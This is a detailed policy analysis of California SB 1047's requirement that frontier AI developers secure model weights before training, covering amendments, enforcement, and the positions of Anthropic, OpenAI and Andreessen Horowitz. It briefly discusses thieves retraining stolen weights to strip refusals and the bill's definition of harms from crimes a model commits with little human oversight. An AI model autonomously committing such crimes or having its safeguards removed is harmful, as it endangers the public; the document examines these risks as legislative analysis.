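# California SB 1047's requirement to secure AI models before training them: supporters, opponents and the veto

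## What the bill required before training could begin

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it to lower the risk that such a model would help cause mass casualties or hundreds of millions of dollars in damage. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Some of its duties concerned the testing and release of finished models, and others applied earlier. One of the earlier duties, Section 22603(a)(1) or "the security clause", would have required a developer to have cybersecurity protections in place before it began to train a model of this size.

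The main thing to protect was the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the files containing the weights can run the model out of the developer's sight and train it further to remove whatever refusals the developer built in. The developer cannot get the copy back. Changing a model also takes far less training than making one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) compared the two in its June analysis of the bill, while discussing a different provision. It cited leaked figures, which it thought roughly right, indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text). According to OpenAI, a model's behaviour begins to change after further training on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at about 200,000 tokens.

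A model's weights exist from the first hours of training, and developers save copies throughout the process. A security duty that began only at release would not cover the months of training.

### Passage through the legislature

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Senate passed it 32-1 on 21 May, the Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day. Wiener's office reported the Assembly vote as 49-15 (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and the final Senate vote as 29-9 (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*), but FastDemocracy's bill history (2024) lists them as 48-16 and 30-9.

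Legislators amended the bill ten times, changing the security clause along with other provisions.

### Which models the clause covered

The final version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), set duties for developers of "covered models". Until 2027, it defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, if that much computing would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training started. A company could also create a new covered model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The company would then become the new model's developer, with a developer's duties.

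The Assembly committee estimated in June 2024 that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the computing power needed for the bill to cover them. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have changed the computing thresholds by regulation, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

The bill used the term "covered model derivative" for copies of a covered model, whether unmodified, altered without fine-tuning, lightly fine-tuned, or combined with other software. The final text appears to contain a drafting error. It counts a lightly fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so, read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 is neither a covered model nor a derivative. The committee's June draft had no such condition. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an explainer sympathetic to the bill,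 treats any copy or modified version as a derivative, which is probably what the drafters meant.

### The wording of the clause

The developer had to "implement reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", so software defences alone would not have been enough. The bill does not define these three types of protection, but the terms are standard in security law. Administrative protections are rules about people, such as who may access the model's weights and who vets staff. Technical protections include encryption, access controls and logging. Physical protections are locks, guards and control over the machines.

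The protections had to prevent unauthorized access, misuse and "unsafe post-training modifications". Unauthorized access covers a thief who copies the weights or an employee who opens files without permission. Misuse covers harmful use of the model, even by someone with legitimate access. The bill does not define "unsafe", but it defines a post-training modification as any change to a model's capabilities, whether by fine-tuning it, connecting it to tools or data, removing its safeguards or building it into other software.

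The level of protection required depended on the model. Measures had to be "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model", including risks from "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". An advanced persistent threat is a skilled and well-resourced attacker, such as a state intelligence service, that gets into an organisation's systems and stays there. The bill's definition covers physical intrusion and deception as well as hacking, so developers also had to consider bribed staff and planted employees. Because the bill named such attackers, a developer could not defend its security by saying it had planned only for ordinary criminals.

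Finally, the clause applied to the covered model and all derivatives "controlled by the developer". It covered a backup on the developer's own servers and, most likely, a copy on rented cloud machines that the developer ran, but not a copy held by an outsider.

Before training, the developer also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, meaning that it could stop the training and every copy of the model under its control. It had to write a safety and security protocol (SSP), a plan for managing the risk that the model would cause a "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or from crimes a model commits with little human oversight, or comparably serious harm. The SSP had to set out tests for that risk and the conditions for a shutdown, and senior staff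 had to be responsible for following it. The developer also had to publish a redacted copy of the SSP, send that copy to the state Attorney General, and take reasonable care to implement any other appropriate precautions.

The SSP had to describe in detail how the developer would meet all its obligations under the act, including the security clause. Each developer would therefore have had to write down its security plan before training and show the Attorney General the full version on request. It could redact from the public copy whatever would endanger public safety or reveal trade secrets.

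### How the clause changed

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the 20 March version of the bill required each developer to consider, before training, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". Only a developer that could not make one had to put cybersecurity protections in place. The determination was a finding that the developer could reasonably rule out the model having a hazardous capability, or coming close to one, even after others had modified it. The developer certified this finding under penalty of perjury.

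By June the bill called this route the "limited duty exemption", and the Assembly privacy committee removed it, partly because of an objection from the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. The Chamber had complained of a "perpetual catch-22" in which a developer had to know what a model could do before training it but could find out only by training it. That overstated the problem somewhat, since a developer without the exemption could still train under the safeguards. But the committee agreed that it was confusing to require an assessment of a model that did not exist. It also argued that exempting some models above the threshold made little sense because the bill was based on the idea that all such models are inherently risky.

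Partly because of an objection from business, the security clause now applied to the developer of every covered model, whatever the developer expected the model to be able to do.

The same amendments made two other changes. The older wording, reconstructed from a June draft that runs the old and new text together, required the protections to prevent theft, malicious use, or "inadvertent release or escape" of the model weights from the developer's custody. The committee replaced that passage with the reference to derivatives under the developer's control. The clause no longer mentioned weights, but it still covered their theft as a form of unauthorized access. The committee also struck out a neighbouring duty not to train a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, so after June the bill still required developers to secure a model before training it but no longer expressly barred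 them from starting.

The committee's June draft of the clause lacks the word "reasonable", which appears in the version that the California Legislature printed on 22 August. If the 20 June amendment kept the committee's wording, the word was added on 3 July, 19 August or 22 August. A July summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) lists the protections without the word, which hints at August, but the summary is a paraphrase and could easily have dropped it. August would also fit the general drift of the bill, as IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reports that amendments relaxed another of its standards, from "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe to "reasonable care".

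### How demanding the standard was

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, was the most thorough public assessment in 2024 of whether a company could keep a determined state out of its systems. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights and described five levels of security, from a system that stops amateurs to one that could withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. They judged that the top level was not yet achievable and that reaching it would take years of investment and probably help from governments.

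If that is right, nobody could have met a duty to stop every advanced persistent threat. The final wording required only protections that were reasonable and appropriate to risks that included such attackers. These attackers vary a great deal, and the clause did not specify which of them a developer had to be able to stop, or how reliably. The legal blog Inside Global Tech similarly read the clause as calling for protections "reasonably designed" to prevent access, misuse and unsafe modification. On that reading, a break-in does not prove a violation, because compliance depends on what the developer had done beforehand.

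California already requires businesses that hold personal information to keep "reasonable security procedures and practices appropriate to the nature of the information", according to a Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of a later bill. SB 1047's security clause similarly set a general standard of reasonableness and adjusted it for what was at stake.

Adding the word "reasonable" probably turned an arguably open-ended duty into one that a careful company could meet. "Appropriate in light of the risks" was already flexible. Under that phrase alone, though, the protections have to match the danger, and if the danger is a foreign intelligence service and a model that could help build a weapon, it is hard to say where the duty stops. "Reasonable" lets a developer also take into account cost, technical feasibility and what its competitors do. But it also made it harder to know, before any dispute,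 what the clause required.

The bill required developers to consider industry best practices, along with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and other standard-setters. It also required the Government Operations Agency to issue its own guidance by 2027, which could explain the pre-training duties in more detail. The bill did not prescribe specific security methods, and one sympathetic explainer presents this as a point in its favour.

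The bill also listed factors for a court to weigh in disputes about "reasonable care", including how a developer's SSP compared with those of companies with comparable models. The security clause refers to reasonable protections, not reasonable care, so the list might not have applied to that clause, but a judge would very likely have consulted it anyway. If the whole industry's protocols are inadequate, such a comparison makes each company's look normal. The bill partly guarded against this by making the factors "relevant but not conclusive".

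### Enforcement

From 1 January 2026, every developer of a covered model would have had to hire an outside auditor each year. The audit would have covered the security clause and the other duties in the same section. The auditor had to record any failure to comply and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then had to publish a redacted report and give the Attorney General the full version on request. The state's binding rules for audits were not due until 1 January 2027, so the first round might have gone ahead without them. The bill also barred developers from preventing employees from reporting noncompliance to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punishing them for doing so.

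The bill required a developer to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it or having good grounds to believe it had happened. Reportable incidents included the theft of a model's weights, unauthorized access to them and their accidental release, but only if the incident "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm. A company might have argued that a particular theft did not increase that risk, although this would have been hard to argue for a model of this size when the thief was unknown.

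What the Attorney General could then do depended on whether there had been harm:

| Remedy | When it was available |
|---|---|
| Court order to comply or to stop | Any violation, with no harm needed |
| Civil penalty, first violation: up to 10% of the cost of the training compute | Only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety |
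| Civil penalty, later violation: up to 30% | The same |

The Attorney General could also sue for damages, including punitive damages, and for legal fees.

A court order was the only real way for the state to act against a developer before any harm occurred, and this option was added late. In the March version, and still in the committee's June summary, even an injunction required harm or an imminent threat. Under the final text, a court could have ordered a developer to fix its security as soon as an audit found the weights badly guarded, but it could not have imposed a penalty unless the poor security had caused one of the listed harms or created an imminent danger.

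The percentages apply to computing costs at market prices. If a developer used $200 million of compute to train a model, a court could impose a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation that met the harm condition, and up to $60 million for a later one. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million.

### Two test cases

No court ever applied the bill, so what follows is a reading of its text and nothing firmer.

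If an intruder copied a model's weights halfway through a planned training run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations costing $200 million, the security duty would already apply, because that duty began before the run did. The timing of the clause matters most in this situation. Whether the developer had broken the duty would depend on its precautions. There would almost certainly be a violation if dozens of people could download the weights without anyone noticing, but there might not be one if a state service used an unknown flaw to get past strong defences.

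The bill's definitions leave room to dispute whether the developer must report the theft within 72 hours. A covered model is one *trained* with more than 10^26 operations, and the stolen copy had been trained with only 0.8 × 10^26. A defence lawyer would argue that it was not yet a covered model, so the reporting rule did not apply. The better reading is that the term includes models still in training, since the bill defines a full shutdown to include stopping "the training of a covered model". On that reading, the developer must report the theft if losing a partly trained model demonstrably raises the risk of a critical harm.

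The developer could also face a penalty, since theft of property is one of the triggers, but a court would first have to accept that this includes a developer's loss of its own files. The maximum penalty for a first violation would be $10 million if the court counted only the compute spent before the theft, or $20 million if the developer went on to finish the run. The developer would have no duty to secure the stolen copy or be able to shut it down, because it would no longer control that copy.

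If a developer trains an open-weight covered model, meaning one whose weights it publishes for anyone to download, the security clause applies in full until the day of release. A leak before then would be a reportable incident. After release, people who download the model have the developer's permission, so their access is authorized. Each download is an unmodified copy and therefore counts as a derivative, but the developer does not control it. If a downloader removes the safeguards, the developer has not broken the security clause.

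The clause's protection of "the covered model" seems better read as limited to copies the developer controls. A model can be misused wherever its copies run, so the clause could be read to cover all of them, but that would make the words about the developer's control almost redundant and turn a cybersecurity duty into a ban on publication. The Assembly committee and the sympathetic explainer both read the neighbouring shutdown duty narrowly, saying it did not extend to copies outside the developer's control.

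Other parts of the bill addressed what could happen after a model's release. A developer could not release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm, and that rule had no exception for copies held by other people. Before release, the developer also had to take reasonable care to build in safeguards against such harm, and its tests had to account for how others might later modify or use the model. A company that planned to give its weights away had more reason to worry about these provisions than about the security clause, which only required it to protect the weights until release.

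## The case for the requirement, and Anthropic's conditional support

The bill's backers wanted developers to secure a model before training it because someone who stole the weights could do harm with them, even if the developer had trained the model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, tested it for months and decided not to release it. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs, made this argument most directly in the press release that launched the bill in February 2024, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Weber warned that the theft of a powerful system "by our adversaries would impose considerable risks on us all", and said that developers of the most advanced systems needed to take significant cybersecurity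 precautions.

Serving officials had said similar things. According to *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary from the AI policy research centre GovAI, National Security Agency head Paul Nakasone and US cyberspace ambassador Nathaniel Fick both warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models.

A company already has reasons to guard its weights, since a rival could use a stolen copy to compete with it. But if someone used a stolen copy for a biological attack or a cyberattack on a power grid, most of the damage would fall on other people, so even a well-run company might protect its weights too little. In a hypothetical case, a $30 million security upgrade cuts the chance of a theft by five percentage points, and a theft would cost the company $200 million and the public $2 billion. The upgrade would save the company an expected $10 million,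 so the company has no financial reason to buy it, although it would save the public another $100 million.

The backers rarely made this argument about theft in particular. Anthropic (2024), the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, wrote more generally in a letter to the legislature that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection began its analysis with an open letter in which current and former employees of leading AI companies said that these companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

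The same committee quoted the Center for New American Security, a think tank, which argued that policymakers who waited for concrete harms before regulating the most advanced AI would almost certainly act too late. The think tank was writing about AI regulation in general, but its argument is especially strong for theft, because neither a fine nor a court order can retrieve a stolen copy of a model.

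### What companies had already promised

Senator Scott Wiener also argued that the bill would require little that was new. When the Assembly passed it, his office quoted him as saying that it "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". A website supporting the bill made the same argument in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, citing promises companies had made to the White House.

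Those promises did cover model weights. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), published that July, several companies committed to investing in protecting "proprietary and unreleased model weights". They would limit access to people whose jobs required it, run a program to detect insider threats, and store and work with the weights in a suitably secure environment. The commitment applied to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model released by then.

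Wiener's description was therefore fair about the subject, but the security clause would have gone further than the companies' voluntary commitments. It would have required protection before training, while the companies had not said when protection had to begin. It also named advanced persistent threats, which the companies had covered only by mentioning insiders and cyber threats in general terms. And nobody could take a company to court under the voluntary commitments just because its security fell short of the clause's standard.

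The two texts also set different standards for adequate protection. The companies promised to treat the weights as core intellectual property, with an insider-threat program to match the protection they gave their most valuable trade secrets, while the clause tied protection to the model's risks. A company that guards its weights only as well as its other secrets is guarding against its own losses, and under the argument about incentives, this level of protection is too low.

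The White House described the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The companies had therefore expected some kind of law, though they had not agreed to SB 1047.

A weakness of the argument from voluntary promises is that the clause would have changed little if the companies were already keeping them, though it would also have burdened them little. If they were not, the clause would have changed more, but Wiener could no longer say that it merely wrote down what they already did. The clause would have been most useful when applied to a developer that had made no such promise, or had made one that no outsider could check.

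### Who spoke about security

Of the backers Wiener's office quoted in February, only Weber discussed theft. The statement is good evidence of why a national security specialist wanted a security duty, but Weber made it before legislators extended the clause to every covered model, so it does not address the final wording.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in machine learning, supported the bill on broader grounds. Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted Hinton as wanting "legislation with real teeth", while Bengio said that sufficiently capable systems needed proper testing and safety measures. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the bill addressed near-term national security risks in practical ways, though he did not single out the protection of weights.

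The sponsors also emphasized other issues. Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice spoke of protecting future generations, and Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spoke of adopting the industry's best practices. Teri Olle of Economic Security California spoke of a market dominated by a handful of companies, and was most interested in CalCompute, the public computing cluster that the bill proposed. In August, Calvin and his colleagues praised the testing requirements and guardrails. An op-ed in Fortune, quoted by IAPP and probably written by Bengio, argued that society should not let companies "grade their own homework", again referring to safety testing.

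These people supported a bill that contained the security clause, and there is no sign that any of them disliked the clause. But they said little about whether it was well designed.

### Anthropic's letter of 23 July

Anthropic, which would have had to comply with the bill, sent its first letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The company did not support the bill as written. It promised its support if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic listed, and said that it "may or may not" support the bill if the legislature made only some of them.

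Anthropic agreed with the bill's backers that future models might help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and that companies needed a legal incentive to prevent this. But it objected to letting the state decide in advance what prevention required. It argued that AI safety was a young field in which best practices were still being researched. Its leaders had spent months writing its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and applying it to a first product launch had exposed many ambiguities. A state agency with no experience of building such models might require the wrong things.

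Anthropic proposed an approach it called deterrence. A company training a model that cost more than $100 million would have to publish an SSP, but the state would not prescribe its contents. If a defect in the SSP materially contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability even if someone else had misused the model. The quality of the SSP would help a court decide whether the company had taken reasonable care.

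Before a catastrophe, the state could act only if a company failed to write, publish or follow an SSP, made materially false statements about it, or posed an imminent and catastrophic risk to public safety.

Anthropic did not list the security clause among the provisions to delete. Its plan would probably have kept the clause's wording but removed most of its enforcement, though this is an inference. If a company promised in its SSP to keep its weights on isolated machines, then let staff copy them to laptops, the state could sue it for not following its own plan. But if a company promised only ordinary password protection and provided it, the state could do nothing unless the danger was imminent, however valuable the model was to a thief. If a thief later used that model to kill many people, the weak plan would count against the company in court.

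Deterrence seems less suited to theft than to most other risks. It works only if somebody can trace the harm to the developer and the developer can pay. A foreign intelligence service might use stolen weights in secret for years, and the damage from a catastrophe could exceed the developer's assets.

Anthropic's reason for holding developers responsible also applies poorly to a stolen model. Anthropic said that a laptop maker cannot realistically prevent a terrorist from using its laptop to plan an attack, whereas a developer can in principle train an AI system not to take part. But a thief can retrain the system to remove its refusals, so a developer's best chance of preventing the harm is to prevent the theft.

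Even so, the plan would have improved security somewhat. Outsiders could have compared the unredacted parts of companies' published plans, and the prospect of liability would have given a careless company some reason to catch up with the others.

The letter's most specific passage on protecting weights proposed an alternative to court-ordered deletion. The Senate Judiciary Committee had described a power for courts to order the deletion of a model and its weights after harm occurred or when a threat was imminent. Anthropic considered this extreme because it could destroy an asset that had taken enormous time and resources to create. It proposed "Full Securing" instead, under which the developer would delete all but a minimal number of copies and store those to a high standard "consistent with best practices". This would reduce the number of copies that could be stolen, but not to zero as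 deletion would.

### The August amendments

The Appropriations Committee approved the bill on 15 August by 11 votes to 3, with what THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) called "some significant amendments". FastDemocracy dates the amended texts to 19 and 22 August. The commentator thezvi, whose *Guide to SB 1047* is sympathetic to the bill, judged that many of the changes followed Anthropic's suggestions. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), compares with the main requests as follows.

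| What Anthropic requested | Result | What the final bill did |
|---|---|---|
| Count the quality of the SSP when judging reasonable care | Adopted | Made it one of the factors for a court |
| Remove uniform pricing rules for computing and AI models | Adopted | Dropped the section |
| Remove references to perjury and criminal penalties | Adopted | Relied on civil enforcement |
| Publish a redacted SSP instead of filing it with a new agency | Mostly adopted | Required publication, with a copy to the Attorney General |
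| Narrow pre-harm enforcement | Partly adopted | Limited penalties to harm or imminent threats, but allowed court orders without either |
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Partly adopted | Abolished it, but gave some of its powers to the Government Operations Agency and kept a supervisory board |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly adopted | Set a $10 million minimum, without the percentage |
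| Replace deletion with "Full Securing" | Partly adopted | Stopped naming deletion as a remedy, but did not add the replacement |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Largely refused | Kept protections that extended to contractors |
| Remove customer checks by operators of large computing clusters | Refused | Kept them |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Refused | Kept the 72-hour limit |
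| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Refused | Kept it |

The bill no longer mentioned deletion, but a court might still have ordered it under its general power to grant any other relief it thought appropriate.

The change to enforcement mattered most for the security clause. An earlier version of the bill, reproduced in a critical blog post, *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, let the state seek a penalty for a violation without showing any harm. The August amendments removed that power but let courts order improvements before any harm occurred.

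Whether this weakened the clause is debatable. thezvi found it "rather scary" to reserve serious fines until after a large harm, but still thought the bill worth passing. If the aim is to prevent theft, though, an early order to fix the defences may be more useful than an early fine. The Attorney General could get that order only after learning of the problem and persuading a judge that the developer was breaking the law.

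### The letter of 21 August

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom a week before the Assembly vote. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as about halfway between the original version and Anthropic's own proposal. The company judged that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this.

Anthropic named three main benefits of the bill. First, companies would have to adopt a safety and security protocol (SSP) and be honest about it. Anthropic thought this mattered because some companies had no such protocol, others had vague ones, and nothing stopped them from making misleading statements. Second, liability would encourage companies to write protocols that worked. Third, companies would have a reason to invest in the science of reducing AI risk. The list covered the security clause only indirectly, because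 an SSP would cover security.

Anthropic still worried that mandatory audits, under rules from the Government Operations Agency, could bring back the prescriptive approach it had opposed. It also objected that the Attorney General could seek court orders to enforce the entire bill before any harm had occurred, and called this "a vector for overreach". That power was the state's main way to enforce the security clause before a theft, so Anthropic's objection conflicted with the backers' argument about timing.

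Anthropic's letter set out the bill's pros and cons to help Newsom decide, but did not endorse the bill or ask him to sign it. Anthropic had offered its support if all its amendments were adopted, and not all of them were. It thought the remaining burdens were manageable as long as the executive branch took "a judicious approach to implementation". The Assembly amended the bill again the day after the letter. In 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a narrower California bill.

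The letter still helped the bill's supporters, because a company that would have had to comply said it could. Anthropic was not neutral, since it already had a safety framework and the bill would have made its competitors write one too. But that does not make its estimate of the burden wrong, and it probably knew more about the cost of complying than most people in the debate.

### Does the objection to fixed rules apply to cybersecurity?

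Anthropic argued against prescriptive rules on the grounds that nobody yet knew what worked. That argument is convincing for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but much less so for controlling who can copy a model's weights. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, which wrote that organizations have "myriad standards and best practices" for the risks of traditional software, while AI risks are in many ways unique. Much of the work of protecting weights, such as restricting access, keeping logs and vetting staff, is part of traditional software security.

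Anthropic seems to have accepted part of this. Its proposal for "Full Securing" assumed that best practices for storing weights existed and that a court could hold a company to them. The White House commitments had also listed specific measures a year earlier.

The objection is stronger for security against the most capable attackers. If RAND was right that nobody could yet keep them out, that security was a research problem as well. The clause also covered misuse and unsafe modification. Deciding whether a legitimate user is misusing a model, or whether a change to it is unsafe, raises the same open questions as the rest of AI safety.

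The clause was also fairly flexible. It let developers choose their own methods, which is close to the adaptable kind of regulation that Anthropic recommended to Newsom. The backers and Anthropic disagreed mainly over who would judge those methods and when. The backers wanted a court to be able to judge them before a theft, while Anthropic mostly wanted to wait until a catastrophe had happened.

*A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors* objected on more practical grounds that no one can keep a patient adversary out of a network, because software and people both have weaknesses. The post added that the bill would create a new way in, since an attacker could compromise the outside auditor and then send the developer an infected file. A commenter replied that the clause required appropriate protections and did not make a developer liable for every break-in. The critic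 answered that investigators would almost certainly blame the developer anyway.

The commenter was right about the text, and the post quoted a version that lacked the word "reasonable". The warning about auditors is fair, although an auditor would need access to documents about the defences more than to the weights themselves. The worry about blame is also reasonable, because precautions tend to look inadequate once they have failed. But Anthropic's plan would have made that problem worse, since courts would usually have judged a company's security only after a catastrophe. A judge considering an order before any theft would not know whether the defences would fail, and would have to assess them on what the developer could have known at the time.

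## Why OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill

OpenAI (2024), the maker of ChatGPT, and Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener that August to oppose the bill. OpenAI wanted the federal government to make such rules and said little about what they should contain. Andreessen Horowitz attacked the bill's contents in detail, and only its letter mentions the security clause.

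### OpenAI's case for federal rules

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, signed the company's letter on 21 August, a week before the Assembly vote. Kwon supported the aim of developing the most advanced systems safely, but objected that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise and resources to manage. Kwon's examples of the state taking on this work were the safety and security protocols (SSPs), the Attorney General's enforcement role and the new Board of Frontier Models.

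Kwon also warned that if states competed with the federal government for scarce specialists, they would dilute "the already limited expertise across agencies". The bill would have needed only a small number of these specialists. The board would have had nine seats, including one each for an expert in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and the Attorney General would have needed advisers too. The bill also relied partly on federal expertise by telling developers to consider federal guidance.

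Kwon's argument for federal regulation has some force for the security clause, although he did not apply it there. Federal agencies know far more than a state attorney general about how foreign intelligence services operate, so they can better judge whether a company's defences could stop one. But a state attorney general can identify some weaknesses without classified information, such as too many employees being able to download a model's weights.

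Kwon also argued on economic grounds that a patchwork of state laws would slow progress, weaken the country against China and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. In the letter, he did not name a company that planned to leave or say which of the bill's duties would cause it to. The security clause seems unlikely to have made OpenAI leave, since the company had already signed the White House commitments on protecting model weights.

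### How well Wiener answered

Wiener replied the same day in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". This is nearly right, because Kwon objected to state bodies enforcing the SSPs but not to any duty placed on developers. Wiener also inferred that OpenAI appeared to accept the core provisions as reasonable, which goes too far. A company that thinks a state should not legislate on a subject has little reason to go through the clauses one by one, so OpenAI's silence on the security clause is weak evidence of approval. Wiener himself left that clause out when he listed the core provisions as safety testing and the ability to shut a model down.

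Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue, but said it had not done so and doubted that it would. Kwon had cited three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported, which he said would give the US AI Safety Institute congressional backing, widen access to research tools and improve AI education. None of these measures would require a developer to secure its weights, so for the time being only a state law could impose that duty. SB 1047 also gave way to federal law wherever the two conflicted, and Gandhi noted in *Setting the Record Straight*, co-sponsor Encode Justice's reply to members of Congress, that Congress could override the bill at any time. Wiener did not answer the point about scarce experts.

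The press release called the warning about departures a "tired argument", saying the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. The bill's text is less clear, because the chapter on developers' duties never mentions doing business in California and defines a developer simply as a person who trains a covered model. Andreessen Horowitz had pointed out this gap three weeks earlier, arguing that courts presume a state's laws apply only within its borders, so a company could avoid the bill by moving out of state.

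A court might well have sided with Wiener in a case about a company with Californian customers. The security clause would have been a harder case than the rules on release, because it could have governed how a company guarded computers in Texas months before it sold anything to a Californian. A company could also have stayed where it was and kept its product out of the state. Representative Zoe Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House science committee, gave the example of Meta withholding a model from Europe because of the rules there. Wiener (2024) replied that avoiding the bill would mean doing no business at all in the world's fifth-largest economy. Most companies would therefore probably have complied, though some might still have delayed a release.

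### Andreessen Horowitz on the cost of security

On 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, replied to a 1 July letter in which Wiener (2024) accused the firm and the startup investor Y Combinator of making false claims about the bill. Going by the dates in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), Ramaswamy was addressing the 3 July version, so some of his objections concern wording that legislators changed later in August.

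Ramaswamy listed the bill's "administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" alongside the SSP, its annual review and the outside audit, and complained that these duties were complex and "expensive and burdensome to comply with", especially for new startups. Andreessen Horowitz did not estimate what the protections would cost, say which were unnecessary or dispute that weights need guarding. Its general partner Anjney Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, had asked lawmakers to "prioritize AI security over safety", but seems to have meant defending the public against AI-assisted attacks such as phishing rather than protecting models from theft.

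The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had called the bill's requirements "not onerous" because they applied only to models costing over $100 million in computing power, the risk assessments matched existing guidelines and companies' own claims, and developers had to be able to shut down only models they controlled. These reasons did not include an estimate of what security would cost. Access controls and logging would probably be a small expense for a company spending $100 million on one model. Defences against an intelligence service might not be, and their cost would have depended on how courts interpreted "reasonable".

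The two sides also disagreed over whether the bill created new liability. Wiener argued that people could already sue any developer whose model contributed to harm, and that the bill let only the Attorney General sue, after a catastrophe. Ramaswamy answered that contracts with users limit many existing claims. Those limits matter little when a model is stolen, since the people it harms usually have no contract with its developer. But Andreessen Horowitz was right that the liability was new, since the bill let the state act before any harm occurred.

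### Whether the thresholds would have caught startups

Andreessen Horowitz called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because several startups it had invested in had each raised well over that amount. But the threshold counted only the cost of computing power for a single model. A startup that raised $150 million could spend $60 million on staff and data and divide the other $90 million equally among three models. Each model would cost $30 million to train, so the bill would cover none of them. Counting only computing power also resolves most of Midha's questions about whether salaries and data would count, although the text leaves some room to argue about abandoned training runs. The bill would have covered a startup that raised $500 million and spent most of it on one model, but few startups have that much money.

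The firm also argued that the bill would soon reach many more companies. It counted three models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. But that threshold applied to fine-tuning an existing covered model. The threshold for models trained from scratch, as these three were, was 10^26 operations, and none of them came from a small startup. At the growth rate the firm used, 4.1 times a year, a developer using 3 × 10^25 operations would reach about 1.2 × 10^26 in a year. The bill would therefore soon have covered the leading companies' models, as its authors intended.

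Ramaswamy thought it "a virtual certainty" that cheaper computing would bring a large number of startups under the bill as well. But because the bill had a $100 million threshold, startups would have come under it by spending more, not because computing became cheaper. A training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations that cost $120 million would be covered, but if computing prices halved, the same run would cost $60 million and would not be. The California Chamber of Commerce made the opposite criticism in its *Floor Alert* (2024), that cheaper and more efficient models could cause critical harms "unchecked". This objection is better, and it still applied after the August amendments, because the state agency could later change the computing threshold but not the $100 million one.

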